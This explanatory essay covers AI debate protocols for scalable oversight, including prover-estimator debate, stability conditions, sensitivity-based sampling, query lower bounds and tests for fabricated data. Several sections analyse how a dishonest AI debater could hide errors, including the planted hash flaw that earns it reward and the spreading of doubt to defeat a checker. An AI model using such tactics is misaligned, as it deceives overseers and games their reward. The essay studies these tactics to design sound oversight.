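With $\rho = 2$ and ten levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/2048 per debate. If the tolerance $\eta$ is 1/8192, a prover that always lies earns at most a quarter of that. But a prover that is wrong on a fifth of questions might still earn as much as an honest one, because the theorem rules this out only for provers that are wrong on more than a quarter. Lowering that threshold to 1% requires a tolerance 25 times smaller, which makes the bound on the estimator's size 625 times larger.

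The guarantees also limit the prover's errors if training reaches an approximate equilibrium. Suppose honest arguments are answerable for all but 1% of questions and stable for all but 1%. If the equilibrium's tolerance is small enough, the prover answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers could check training by measuring the prover's average payoff, since a payoff below the known threshold would mean that training had failed.

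This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The prover commits first because the proof constructs an estimator for one particular prover. In practice, developers would update the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The successor protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes the estimator's dependence on a particular prover.

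### Probabilities the prover can't tell from the truth

The right probabilities for the estimator to give are easy to see in the example with one false subclaim in five. But a prover may have partial knowledge of its subclaims, and the estimator's probabilities have to allow for that. The proof relies on indistinguishability, which means that the prover can't tell the true answers from answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities.

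Let $h(x)$ be the estimator's probabilities in situation $x$, which includes the question and the subclaims. Let $F$ be a set of tests, each of which looks at the situation, a list of answers $z$ and the estimator's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimator is indistinguishable from the truth, up to $\delta$, if every test $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{z \text{ true}}\big[f(x, z, h(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim h(x)}\big[f(x, z, h(x))\big]\Big| < \delta.$$

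The first average uses the true answers, and the second uses answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities. Both are also taken over the distribution of situations.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 subclaims are true and the prover can't tell which. An estimator that says 70% every time passes every test the prover could run. But if the prover knows that subclaims about energy are true 90% of the time and the rest 50%, the same answer fails, because the prover could test the energy subclaims alone. The estimator has to learn only the distinctions that the prover can use, such as this one.

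The prover's reward is itself such a test. Computing it takes the prover's own choices and a little arithmetic, so the reward must be nearly the same whether the answers are true or drawn at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover can therefore expect less than $2\delta$ from each round. The opening reward adds at most $\delta$ to what the prover earns for its correct answers. They set $\delta$ to $\eta/(2d+1)$, which keeps the total of these gains below $\eta$. With $d = 10$ levels and $\eta = 1/8192$, $\delta$ is 1/172,032.

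To show that such an estimator exists, the proof describes a way to construct one.

1. Start with equal probabilities for all $2^q$ combinations of answers.
2. Look for a test that can tell these probabilities from the truth.
3. Shift the probabilities to reduce the difference that the test found.
4. Repeat until no test succeeds.

This is a form of gradient descent, a method that improves a solution through many small corrections. A standard theorem shows that the number of corrections needed is at most proportional to $1/\delta^2$. The finished estimator applies the list of corrections, consulting the prover where a correction requires it, so a short list gives a small circuit.

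Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because step 2 compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that getting those answers would take exponential computation, and having them would make the debate unnecessary. The proof shows that a limited-length list of corrections exists, but it gives no feasible way to write it down.

Developers would have to hope that training finds an equally good estimator from the rewards in actual debates. The theorem limits the computation that the finished estimator uses in a debate, but not the computation needed to train it. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case sketch, asked whether the existence of small estimators might be too weak a result to matter in practice.

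### When the bound beats checking everything

Even the finished estimator can be very large. Take $q = 5$, $\rho = 2$, $d = 10$ and $\eta = 1/8192$. Substituting these into the formula and ignoring the unknown constants gives

$$5 \times 2^{15} \times 10^2 \times 8192^2 \times n \approx 10^{15}\,n.$$

The whole tree has $5^{10}$ leaves, or about $10^7$. For a question of 1,000 bits, the bound allows the estimator around 100 billion gates per leaf. Writing out the whole argument, as doubly-efficient debate requires, would take far less computation.

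In this example, the bound shrinks relative to the number of leaves as the tree gets deeper. The tolerance $\eta$ has to be smaller than the honest payoff of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, or lying could have as high a payoff as honesty. Because the bound contains $1/\eta^2$, each extra level multiplies it by about $\rho^2$, while the number of leaves grows by a factor of $q$. The bound therefore ends up below the number of leaves in the long run only if $\rho^2$ is less than $q$. Here the factors are 4 and 5. If $\eta$ stays at a quarter of the honest payoff, the bound drops below the number of leaves at about 115 levels, even ignoring the factor $n$. By then the tree has around $10^{80}$ leaves. With $\rho = 3$, the bound would never drop below the number of leaves, because 9 is more than 5.

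Wider splits increase the gap between $\rho^2$ and $q$, but they soon become impractical because of the factor $2^{3q}$, which comes from having to handle every combination of answers. For $q = 20$, this factor is already about $10^{18}$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat $q$ as a constant that doesn't grow with the question.

This upper bound has to cover every possible prover, so the estimator a debate needs may be much smaller. For example, giving five subclaims 80% each takes almost no computation. But the promise that the honest side needs only "comparable" computation describes how the required computation grows, and it may not hold for arguments of realistic size.

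Prover-estimator debate gives a stronger training signal for honesty. An opponent that attacks branches at random reaches a single false leaf in about one debate in ten million. In prover-estimator debate, being honest earns a reward of at least 1/2048 per debate, so the incentive is thousands of times stronger if the estimator is good enough.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

The estimator may be the dishonest one. Suppose a claim is true and depends on five subclaims all being true, which they are. The estimator assigns the claim a probability of 0%. In the first round, it treats exactly one subclaim as false, with each equally likely to be the one, so it assigns each a probability of 80%. This agrees with its earlier answer, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check. The estimator does the same at the next level, where it assigns each subclaim a probability of 96%.

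The same probabilities defeated the obfuscated argument. This argument is sound, but the estimator's error still shrinks to a fifth of its size at every level. After ten levels, the prover can show only that the estimator was off by one ten-millionth, so it gains almost nothing to make up for losing the opening reward of 1/2048.

Stability limits how fast the error can shrink. A split is $\rho$-stable if, whenever the chance of a wrong answer is at most $\varepsilon$ for each subclaim, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For example, suppose a claim has four true subclaims and holds if at least three are true. To make the claim look certainly false, the estimator has to make at least two subclaims false in every draw. At least one subclaim then has an error of 50% or more, so this split is 2-stable.

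The table covers an estimator that starts by calling a true claim certainly false and then stays consistent. For each level, it shows the smallest possible value of the estimator's largest error.

| Levels down | Five subclaims, all needed | Four subclaims, three needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the honest prover ends up with at least 1/1024, which more than makes up for the lost opening reward of 1/2048. If the estimator instead switches to the truth partway through, the prover gets a reward for the inconsistency. The weights grow by a factor of $\rho$ per round so that these later rewards always outweigh the earlier losses. The estimator's best strategy against an honest prover is therefore to be honest too.

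The designers could accept the fragile argument by setting $\rho$ to 5. The honest payoff would then be about one in 49 million. With each level, the bound on the estimator's size would grow 25-fold, while the number of leaves would grow 5-fold.

In code review, stability means the prover has to supply enough tests to show that the program probably works even if the estimator has some doubt about each test. The prover therefore can't rely on a single decisive test.

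### The 2026 correction

The 2025 version of the paper used a different definition of stability, which mistakenly required the main claim to be less uncertain than the subclaims. *Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an estimator that believes each subclaim with 90% probability and should therefore believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

This can happen if the errors are independent. With three subclaims at 90% each and a majority vote, the conclusion is about 97% likely. But the estimator chooses the probabilities, and it can make the errors coincide by assigning a 10% chance to all three subclaims being false together. Each subclaim still has a probability of 90%, and so does the conclusion. The same problem arises with any rule for combining the subclaims that makes the conclusion false when they are all false.

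The old definition missed such cases because it limited the error in each subclaim's probability separately for every set of earlier answers. Once an earlier answer is wrong, an estimator whose errors coincide gives a very different probability for the next answer, so the old condition didn't apply to it.

The July 2026 revision limits each subclaim's overall chance of error and allows the errors to coincide in any way, so $\rho$ must be at least 1 for any split whose subclaims could overturn the conclusion. The 2025 version had assumed that $\rho$ was one half. The correction also changed the guaranteed honest payoff from roughly $1/n$ to $1/\rho^{d+1}$, so the honest side's reward now depends directly on how sensitive its argument is.

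### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, but she didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. She had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem, in which the judge has to distinguish some honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

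The fragile argument with five subclaims supports her point, because the estimator can defeat it with the same probabilities whether its conclusion is true or false. The honest physics argument trees from 2020 are probably fragile too, because a judge often had to be at least 99% confident in individual steps. Prover-estimator debate would stop the dishonest physics arguments from winning, but the honest side still couldn't use its long arguments to establish the right answer.

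Irving replied that he agreed. The post had already said that it offered one route to stability and didn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The paper argues that unstable arguments make debate less useful but not less safe, because a dishonest prover can't benefit from them either. This is an improvement on rules under which obfuscated arguments win, but the dilemma from 2020 remains for any question whose only honest arguments are unstable.

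Barnes described two other ways the problem might be manageable. The first is that obfuscation may be rare in practice. She thought it plausible that her recipe for building false arguments fails under fairly weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge. There may also usually be a short, stable argument for anything the debaters know. She suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Her counterexample was again a model's knowledge of how to translate a language.

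The second is a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. In a proof that a primality test works, mathematical concepts let the debaters judge quickly whether a lemma is correct, but they have no such help in the argument from intervals. Prover-estimator debate doesn't distinguish between these cases. Even if both sides could check any lemma in a long proof, a dishonest estimator can place a little doubt on each of many steps, and the prover gets almost no reward for being right.

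### What both debaters have to know

The soundness guarantee assumes that the prover doesn't know more than the estimator. A commenter on the post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. The paper represents these heuristics as a set of functions that both sides can call.

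A planted flaw shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the prover picks a random 128-bit string, computes its 256-bit hash, and includes the subclaim that no 128-bit string has this hash. This is true of nearly all 256-bit values, so an estimator with no information about where the hash came from gives the subclaim a probability close to 100%. The prover can then challenge that probability as too high and reveal the string. The rules reward the prover for any error it can find in the estimator's probabilities, so it collects the reward even though the false subclaim was its own.

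Irving's answer to such cases is to let the estimator see the prover's thoughts or its context, which would include the string. If the two are also similar models, he thinks the prover shouldn't be able to hide anything. But he said this won't hold if the prover is a very different or stronger model, and that any protocol of this type needs a guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows. Running two copies of the same model is easier than verifying that one can read everything the other has worked out, especially if some of it is never written down.

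### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to act as the prover and the estimator. They trained the estimator to match the judge's answers on the subclaims and the prover to earn rewards from the debates. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and stronger models acted as the judge. Most of the work used a model with 1 billion parameters, and further runs used models with 3 and 8 billion.

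Neither role learned much. In the main runs, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

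Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, not just a problem of scale. Their evidence is weak, since all the models were small and none produced reliable splits. The trees were also shallow, and the experiment included no arguments with hidden flaws, so it didn't test whether the rules protect against obfuscation. It does show that a game with the right equilibrium can still be hard to train. This matters for the theorem because its estimator comes from a procedure that nobody can run.

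## How many subclaims a lie must get wrong

The number of false subclaims a lie needs depends on how the argument combines its subclaims. If a conclusion requires all of 99 subclaims to be true, one false subclaim is enough to overturn it. Suppose instead that a majority vote decides, and a debater says that 66 of the 99 are true. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 are really true, so at least 17 of the 66 must be false. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of hitting a false one, even with no knowledge of the subject.

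*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, October 2026) builds a debate protocol on this observation. In its example, an AI system called Alice has finished a social-science project and claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Bob, the other debater, checks a random paper from those Alice counts as support. His chance of picking one that doesn't support the assumption depends on how large a majority she claims.

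| Supporting papers claimed, out of 99 | Fewest that must be wrong if there is no majority | Bob's chance of picking a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 1 in 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 1 in 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 1 in 2 |

### Spreading errors and sampling for them

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any rule for combining subclaims. Let $z$ be the list of answers that Alice gives to $q$ subclaims, and let $f$ be the rule that turns them into a conclusion. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them were reversed, would change the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity of $f$ at $z$ is the largest possible value of

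$$\sum_{B} w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_B \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every subclaim } i,$$

where $B$ runs over the sensitive blocks. This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are weighted sums.

The program describes a liar's best way to hide its errors. Let $\rho$ be the program's largest value. The liar picks one block at random, with probability $w_B/\rho$, and gets the answers in that block wrong. The conclusion is then always wrong, but each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $1/\rho$. Higher sensitivity lets the liar make each subclaim less likely to be wrong.

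Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each subclaim a weight $t_i \ge 0$ and minimises

$$\sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

Bob uses these weights to sample, picking subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. Every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of $\rho$, so whichever block the liar chose, Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$.

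If all 99 subclaims must be true, each is a sensitive block by itself and must have weight 1 in the dual, so the sensitivity is 99. For a majority vote with 66 of the 99 subclaims claimed true, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of those 66. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the constraints, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If exactly two thirds are claimed true, the value approaches 4, the figure that Li and his co-authors use, as the number of subclaims grows.

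Subclaims can have different weights. Suppose a medicine is worth approving if it is safe and at least two of three trials found that it works, and Alice says that all four subclaims are true. The safety subclaim gets a weight of 1 because it can overturn the conclusion alone, and each trial gets 1/2 because two of them must be wrong to overturn it. The sensitivity is the sum of these weights, 2.5. Bob checks the safety subclaim 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time, so if the conclusion is false, he has at least a 40% chance of checking a subclaim that Alice got wrong.

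This is the same condition as the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2026 revision of their paper that a split is $\rho$-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most $\rho$.

### The protocol

The debaters agree in advance on a depth $d$, a limit $\rho$ and a rule for combining subclaims. Alice states her answer. Each round then has three steps.

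1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims and gives an answer to each. If these answers don't combine into her answer to the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the sensitivity is above $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim at random using the weights from the dual, and the debate continues with that subclaim and Alice's answer to it.

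After $d$ rounds, the judge answers the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

An honest Alice who knows the right answers and has a decomposition within the limit always wins. A lying Alice loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. If her answer to the current claim is wrong, she must also have answered at least one subclaim wrongly, since correct answers would have combined into the correct conclusion. Correcting all her wrong answers to the subclaims would change the conclusion, so those subclaims form a sensitive block. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$, which leaves Alice with a wrong answer to defend in the next round. After $d$ rounds, the probability that she is still defending a wrong answer or has already failed a check is at least $\rho^{-d}$, however she adapts her splits to Bob's earlier choices.

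With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, a lie loses at least one run in 1,024 on average. A tree of width 99 and the same depth has $99^5$ leaves, or about 9.5 billion. The gap between these two numbers comes from how many errors the liar needs. If every split is a majority vote with 66 of 99 subclaims claimed true, a false conclusion requires at least $17^5$ false leaves, about 1.4 million, whereas one would be enough if every subclaim had to hold.

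Repeating the debate about 4,700 times catches the lie with 99% probability. Across those runs, Alice gives about 2.3 million answers and the judge gives 4,700. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one ruling from the judge, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion leaves.

The calculation assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge gets 1% of leaves wrong at random, an honest Alice loses about 47 of the 4,700 runs, and a liar may lose only about 52. Asking several people about the leaf whenever Alice loses would remove most of these random errors, but not errors that people share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes debate as a way to skip steps of a computation too large to run in full, typically a tree with human answers at the leaves. If people consistently misjudge some kind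 of leaf, even the full computation gives the wrong answer, so sampling it more often doesn't help.

### An opponent that needs no knowledge

Prover-estimator debate covers the same class of problems, but its soundness guarantee holds only on average and for one prover at a time. The October protocol limits what Alice can gain by lying on each question, whatever her strategy. Where a decomposition within the limit exists, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that dominant-strategy equilibria are much easier to train for.

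Bob's task is also much smaller than the estimator's. With five subclaims per split and ten levels, he solves ten linear programs, each with five weights and at most 31 sensitive blocks. (Wide splits need a simple combining rule. A list of 99 subclaims can have up to $2^{99}$ sensitive blocks, although for a majority vote the answer is a single division.)

Bob never has to judge whether a subclaim is true. He only solves the linear program and draws a random number, so an ordinary program could do his job. Obfuscating an argument so that Bob can't find the flaw doesn't help, because the sampling doesn't require him to find it. A lie is protected by its argument's sensitivity, which the second step limits.

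If the opponent needs no knowledge, the debate may work without one. The single-prover proofs of Chen and colleagues rely on a related condition. If a program's output stays the same even when up to a quarter of the judge's answers are wrong, giving every answer the same weight keeps the sensitivity at about 4. Their method requires a computation that is fixed in advance, whereas the October protocol lets Alice choose her splits during the debate.

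### True conclusions with narrow margins

The sensitivity check also defeats some honest arguments. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support Alice's claim and the limit is 4. If she reports this accurately, the sensitivity is 50, so she loses at once.

Alice does better by exaggerating. If she says that 66 papers support the claim, 16 of those answers are wrong, and Bob picks one of them 24% of the time. If she instead gives the wrong conclusion and says that 66 papers fail to support the claim, 17 answers are wrong, and Bob picks one 26% of the time. So the protocol gives her hardly any reason to prefer the right conclusion, and a strong reason to misreport the evidence. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is within the limit. But developers can't rely on the protocol as an incentive for honesty on close questions.

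Li and his co-authors consider the restriction natural because they think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and would collapse if a single step were wrong. That is a good reason not to trust such an argument, but its conclusion may still be true. Barnes's objection that debate has to be able to establish such conclusions also applies here.

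### Why no protocol can do much better

The number of runs can't fall much below $\rho^d$ for any protocol that treats the judge as a black box. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves this for a very well-equipped checker. The checker sees the whole tree of claims, has an honest Bob working for it, and may question Alice as much as it likes. To answer correctly with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, it must still make at least

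$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

queries to the judgment oracle if every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. For $\rho = 4$, five levels and a 5% chance of error, that is about 920 queries, while the October protocol needs about 3,070 runs with one query each.

The proof constructs an error that a given checker will probably miss. Suppose a tree has ten levels and each claim needs all five of its subclaims, so that one false leaf out of 9.8 million overturns the conclusion. A checker that makes 1,000 queries leaves at least one leaf with no more than about a 1 in 9,800 chance of being queried. If a second judge disagrees with the first about that leaf alone, the right conclusion is different for the second judge, but the checker almost never queries the leaf that would reveal this. For other combining rules, the proof uses a sensitive block of leaves instead of a single leaf.

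The bound counts both Bob's queries and the judge's, including any Bob uses to predict what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with the bound because the debaters go through every leaf, even though a person rules on only one.

The proof also assumes that each leaf contains a different question. If they all contained the same one, a single query would settle the debate. More importantly, it assumes that the judge's answer to one question could change without affecting any other answer, but human judgements are more connected than that. For example, someone who accepts that ice floats on a lake will probably accept that it floats on the sea. A debater who knows how such answers are connected may need far fewer queries. The bound therefore applies to protocols that ignore these connections.

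### Opening the black box

The theorem IP = PSPACE, from complexity theory, shows what a checker can gain by looking inside a computation. IP is the class of problems that a single untrusted prover can settle for a polynomial-time checker who asks random questions. The proof turns a computation into a polynomial. For example, "$x$ and $y$" is the same as $xy$ when both values are 0 or 1, but $xy$ also has a value at $x = 3$ and $y = 5$.

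Encoding a table of answers as a polynomial spreads out errors that would otherwise be easy to hide. Suppose a table holds about a million yes-or-no answers, one for each combination of 20 bits. Exactly one polynomial agrees with the table and has no variable raised to a power above 1. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime close to a million, changing one entry in the table changes the polynomial at more than 99.99% of all points. A checker who tests one random point will therefore almost certainly detect a single false answer among the million.

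Nobody can carry out that test with human judgement. Most of the points don't correspond to any question a judge could be asked, and working out the value at such a point generally requires the whole table. Treating those values as extra evidence doesn't help, because the honest debater would have to know them. IP = PSPACE can fail if a computation can query an arbitrary black box.

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when every party can query the same black box, whatever the box contains. In AI safety, the box may stand for a person's preferences, a random function or a powerful problem solver, and a protocol that relativises will work with any of them. Nobody has the source code for a person's preferences, so a protocol that needs the code may work in theory but be useless with human judges. Doing without the code makes a protocol less powerful, but competition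 between two debaters can restore some of the lost power, as it does in doubly-efficient debate. This is one reason to use debate.

Li and his co-authors see two possible ways past their bound. One is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps in a way that exploits her computational limits. The other is to relax the black-box assumption. They think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE will carry over to human judgement, since that would essentially mean reading the code that implements human judgement, but some weaker assumption about how people judge might be enough. Chen and colleagues, for example, have a method for black boxes that compute low-degree polynomials, though it isn't obvious that human judgement has any structure of this kind.

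### Proofs and pooled evidence

Mathematical proofs are about as sensitive as arguments can be. A proof with 1,024 steps has a sensitivity of 1,024, because an error in any step invalidates it. Splitting the proof into halves, then quarters and so on doesn't reduce its sensitivity. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, but there are ten levels of splits, and their sensitivities multiply to $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

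Arguments that pool evidence are less sensitive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect low values of $\rho$ in empirical science and in legal arguments, where many uncertain pieces of evidence together support a conclusion. Many real arguments mix the two forms. For example, a conviction may require the prosecution to prove three elements of an offence, each of which rests on a large body of evidence with a two-thirds majority. The first split has a sensitivity of 3 and the second about 4, so Bob reaches a wrong answer at least once in 12 attempts. His chance stays workable with a few splits where every part must hold, but a long chain of them makes it too small.

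A low sensitivity also depends on a valid combining rule. The protocol assumes that correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct conclusion. This assumption can fail. For example, a majority of published papers can be wrong about a statistical assumption even if Alice describes every one of them accurately.

### Voting and independence

The 2025 version of the prover-estimator debate paper included a method for turning an unstable argument into a stable one. It requires several independent pieces of evidence for each basic claim the judge rules on, and takes a majority vote among them. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who used majority votes to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

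If a conclusion needs five claims to be true, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion fails 41% of the time. If each claim is instead decided by the majority of nine pieces of evidence, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and the conclusion fails in about 0.4% of cases.

Voting makes things worse when a liar chooses where the errors go, raising the sensitivity from the original argument's 5 to 9. The liar has to falsify five of the nine pieces of evidence for one claim, so Bob samples from 45 pieces, five of which are wrong. Voting helps only if errors are independent, and a liar has no reason to make them so. The July 2026 revision defines stability in a way that lets errors coincide. It leaves out the voting construction, although its introduction still describes it.

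Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the method needs independent evidence to be safe as well as useful, and that the protocol doesn't check for independence. For example, nine laboratories might report the same wrong boiling point because they bought thermometers from the same faulty batch. Each subclaim, that a certain laboratory measured a certain temperature, is true, but the vote still gives a false conclusion. The liar needs no false subclaims, so Bob has none to find. Such an argument can take little work to build, because one misleading source can supply many apparently separate pieces of evidence. Someone other than the debaters would have to establish that the evidence is independent, and it is unclear whether human judges can do this reliably even for three pieces.

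Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem for proofs. They hope that every relevant question either depends precisely on every subclaim, as a mathematical proof does, or rests on noisy evidence. Debaters could then submit mathematical subclaims as computer-checked proofs in Lean and debate only the rest. A million-step proof would become a single leaf, so its length would no longer add to the argument's sensitivity.

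Somebody still has to write the formal proof, so for that part of the argument the honest debater has to do the full check that recursive debate was supposed to avoid. A person also has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in the debate. The physics arguments from 2020 don't clearly belong to either group. They depend on many steps being correct, as a proof does, but the steps are judgements about ice, water and pressure in ordinary language, which nobody has translated into Lean.

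## Fabricated data and the cost of detecting it

Many arguments depend on a measurement. In the debate about whether caffeine helps students learn, one subclaim might be that a group of 60 students averaged 71 on an exam. An opponent with enough computing time can factor RSA-2048 or check every line of a proof, because the number or the proof contains all the information needed, but no amount of computing time reveals what the 60 students scored. If someone invented the average, the opponent needs evidence from outside the debate, such as the exam papers, the university's records or a new experiment. The search then requires money, access and waiting as well as computation.

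A debater that invents a measurement knows it did so, as with other planted flaws, and an opponent might discover this by reading the debater's activations. This method fails if the debater cites a published study that contains fabricated data. Both debaters may be unaware of the fabrication, and the one that benefits did no work to produce it.

### What the numbers alone can reveal

A test on the numbers can only detect a difference between invented data and genuine data. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, measures how large that difference is. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), restates a limit that holds for every detector:

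$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

The AUROC is the chance that the detector finds a random fake more suspicious than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose genuine readings end in an even digit half the time and invented ones 60% of the time, with no other difference. For one reading, $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.1 and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. The limit rises to about 0.95 for 100 independent readings and above 0.999 for 1,000, so a slightly inaccurate fabricator is easier to detect with more data. If the fabricator can sample from the true distribution, $\mathrm{TV}$ is zero for any number of readings, and no test on the numbers can do better than guessing.

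Theorists have worked out how many samples it takes to detect a difference. Suppose each record has one of $n$ possible values, and the fake distribution differs from the true one by at least $\varepsilon$, adding up the differences in probability over all the values. *Quantum Closeness Testing* (2019) lists the known results for ordinary computers. If the tester knows the true distribution, the number of samples needed is of order

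$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the tester has only samples from both distributions, it is of order

$$\max\left(\frac{n^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

One way to detect fabricated data is to count pairs of identical records. Suppose that genuine records are equally likely to be any of $n = 10{,}000$ values, and that the distribution of the fake data differs from this one by at least $\varepsilon = 0.5$. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that $6\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ records, here 2,400, keep the chance of a false alarm to at most one in four, so the tester never needs to see most of the 10,000 values. Those records form about 2.9 million pairs, of which about 288 should match if the data are genuine. Fake data should contain at least 360 matches, because their uneven distribution produces matches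 at least $1 + \varepsilon^2$ times as often.

*Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) shows that, when $n$ is large, the number of samples needed grows only with the square root of $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. Reducing that chance from one in four to one in a million requires only about three times as many samples. Not knowing the true distribution also multiplies the number by about three in this example, ignoring constants.

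Real records have far more than 10,000 possible values. If a patient's record has 20 fields with ten possible values each, $n$ is $10^{20}$, and the formula for a known distribution gives a sample size of about 40 billion patients. No trial is that large, so investigators cannot test for every possible difference. They look for mistakes that fabricators tend to make, and a fabricator who avoids them may go undetected.

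An untrusted debater can reduce the number of samples a judge needs. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) describes earlier work by Herman and Rothblum on a verifier who wants to know, for instance, how many different values a distribution can produce. Alone, the verifier needs close to $N$ samples for a distribution over $N$ values. With help from a prover who has full access to the distribution but may lie, it needs only about $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million values, it needs roughly a thousand samples instead of a million. The verifier has to draw those samples itself, because a prover who supplied them could invent them to fit its claim.

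### Impossible averages and improbable groups

The simplest forensic checks use arithmetic. In 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers published GRIM, a test of whether a reported average is possible. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a reported average of 6.98. Their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 174 gives an average of 6.96 and 175 gives 7.00, so no set of answers gives 6.98.

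With 25 people, only a quarter of two-decimal averages are possible, so someone who made up six averages without thinking would pass every check about once in 4,000 attempts. The test weakens as samples grow, and *Statistical heartburn*, which applied it to four papers from a Cornell University food laboratory, notes that it works only for samples below 100 when averages have two decimals. The test also misses averages computed from a made-up list of answers, because those are always possible. A failed check often indicates carelessness rather than fabrication.

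The program statcheck recomputes the statistical results in a paper. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, validation studies found that it catches more than 83% of errors and passes more than 96% of sound results. Those rates are for reporting errors, which a fabricator can avoid by using software to compute the statistics from the fake data.

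John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, developed a way to check data from randomised trials. Chance decides each patient's group, so the groups' average ages and heights should differ by predictable amounts before treatment starts. If the averages are too similar or too different, something may be wrong with the data. This is one of the few cases where an investigator knows the distribution that genuine data should follow.

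In 2012 Carlisle applied the idea to one researcher's trials. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample of randomized controlled trials* reports that the subsequent investigation led to 172 retractions. He later screened 5,087 published trials using 72,261 averages, by The Pharmaceutical Journal's count. A strict threshold flagged about 1.6% of the trials that journals had not already retracted, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

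### Summaries and spreadsheets

That figure may be low mainly because the test misses false data. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of each patient's values, and in six (2%) of the 373 trials for which he had none.

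The two groups were not comparable. At first Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal requested them for all trials from the countries that submitted the most manuscripts. Trials with spreadsheets may therefore have contained more false data to begin with. Comparing trials before and after the policy change is somewhat fairer. The share of trials with spreadsheets rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Fabrication itself is unlikely to have become seven times as common in a few months.

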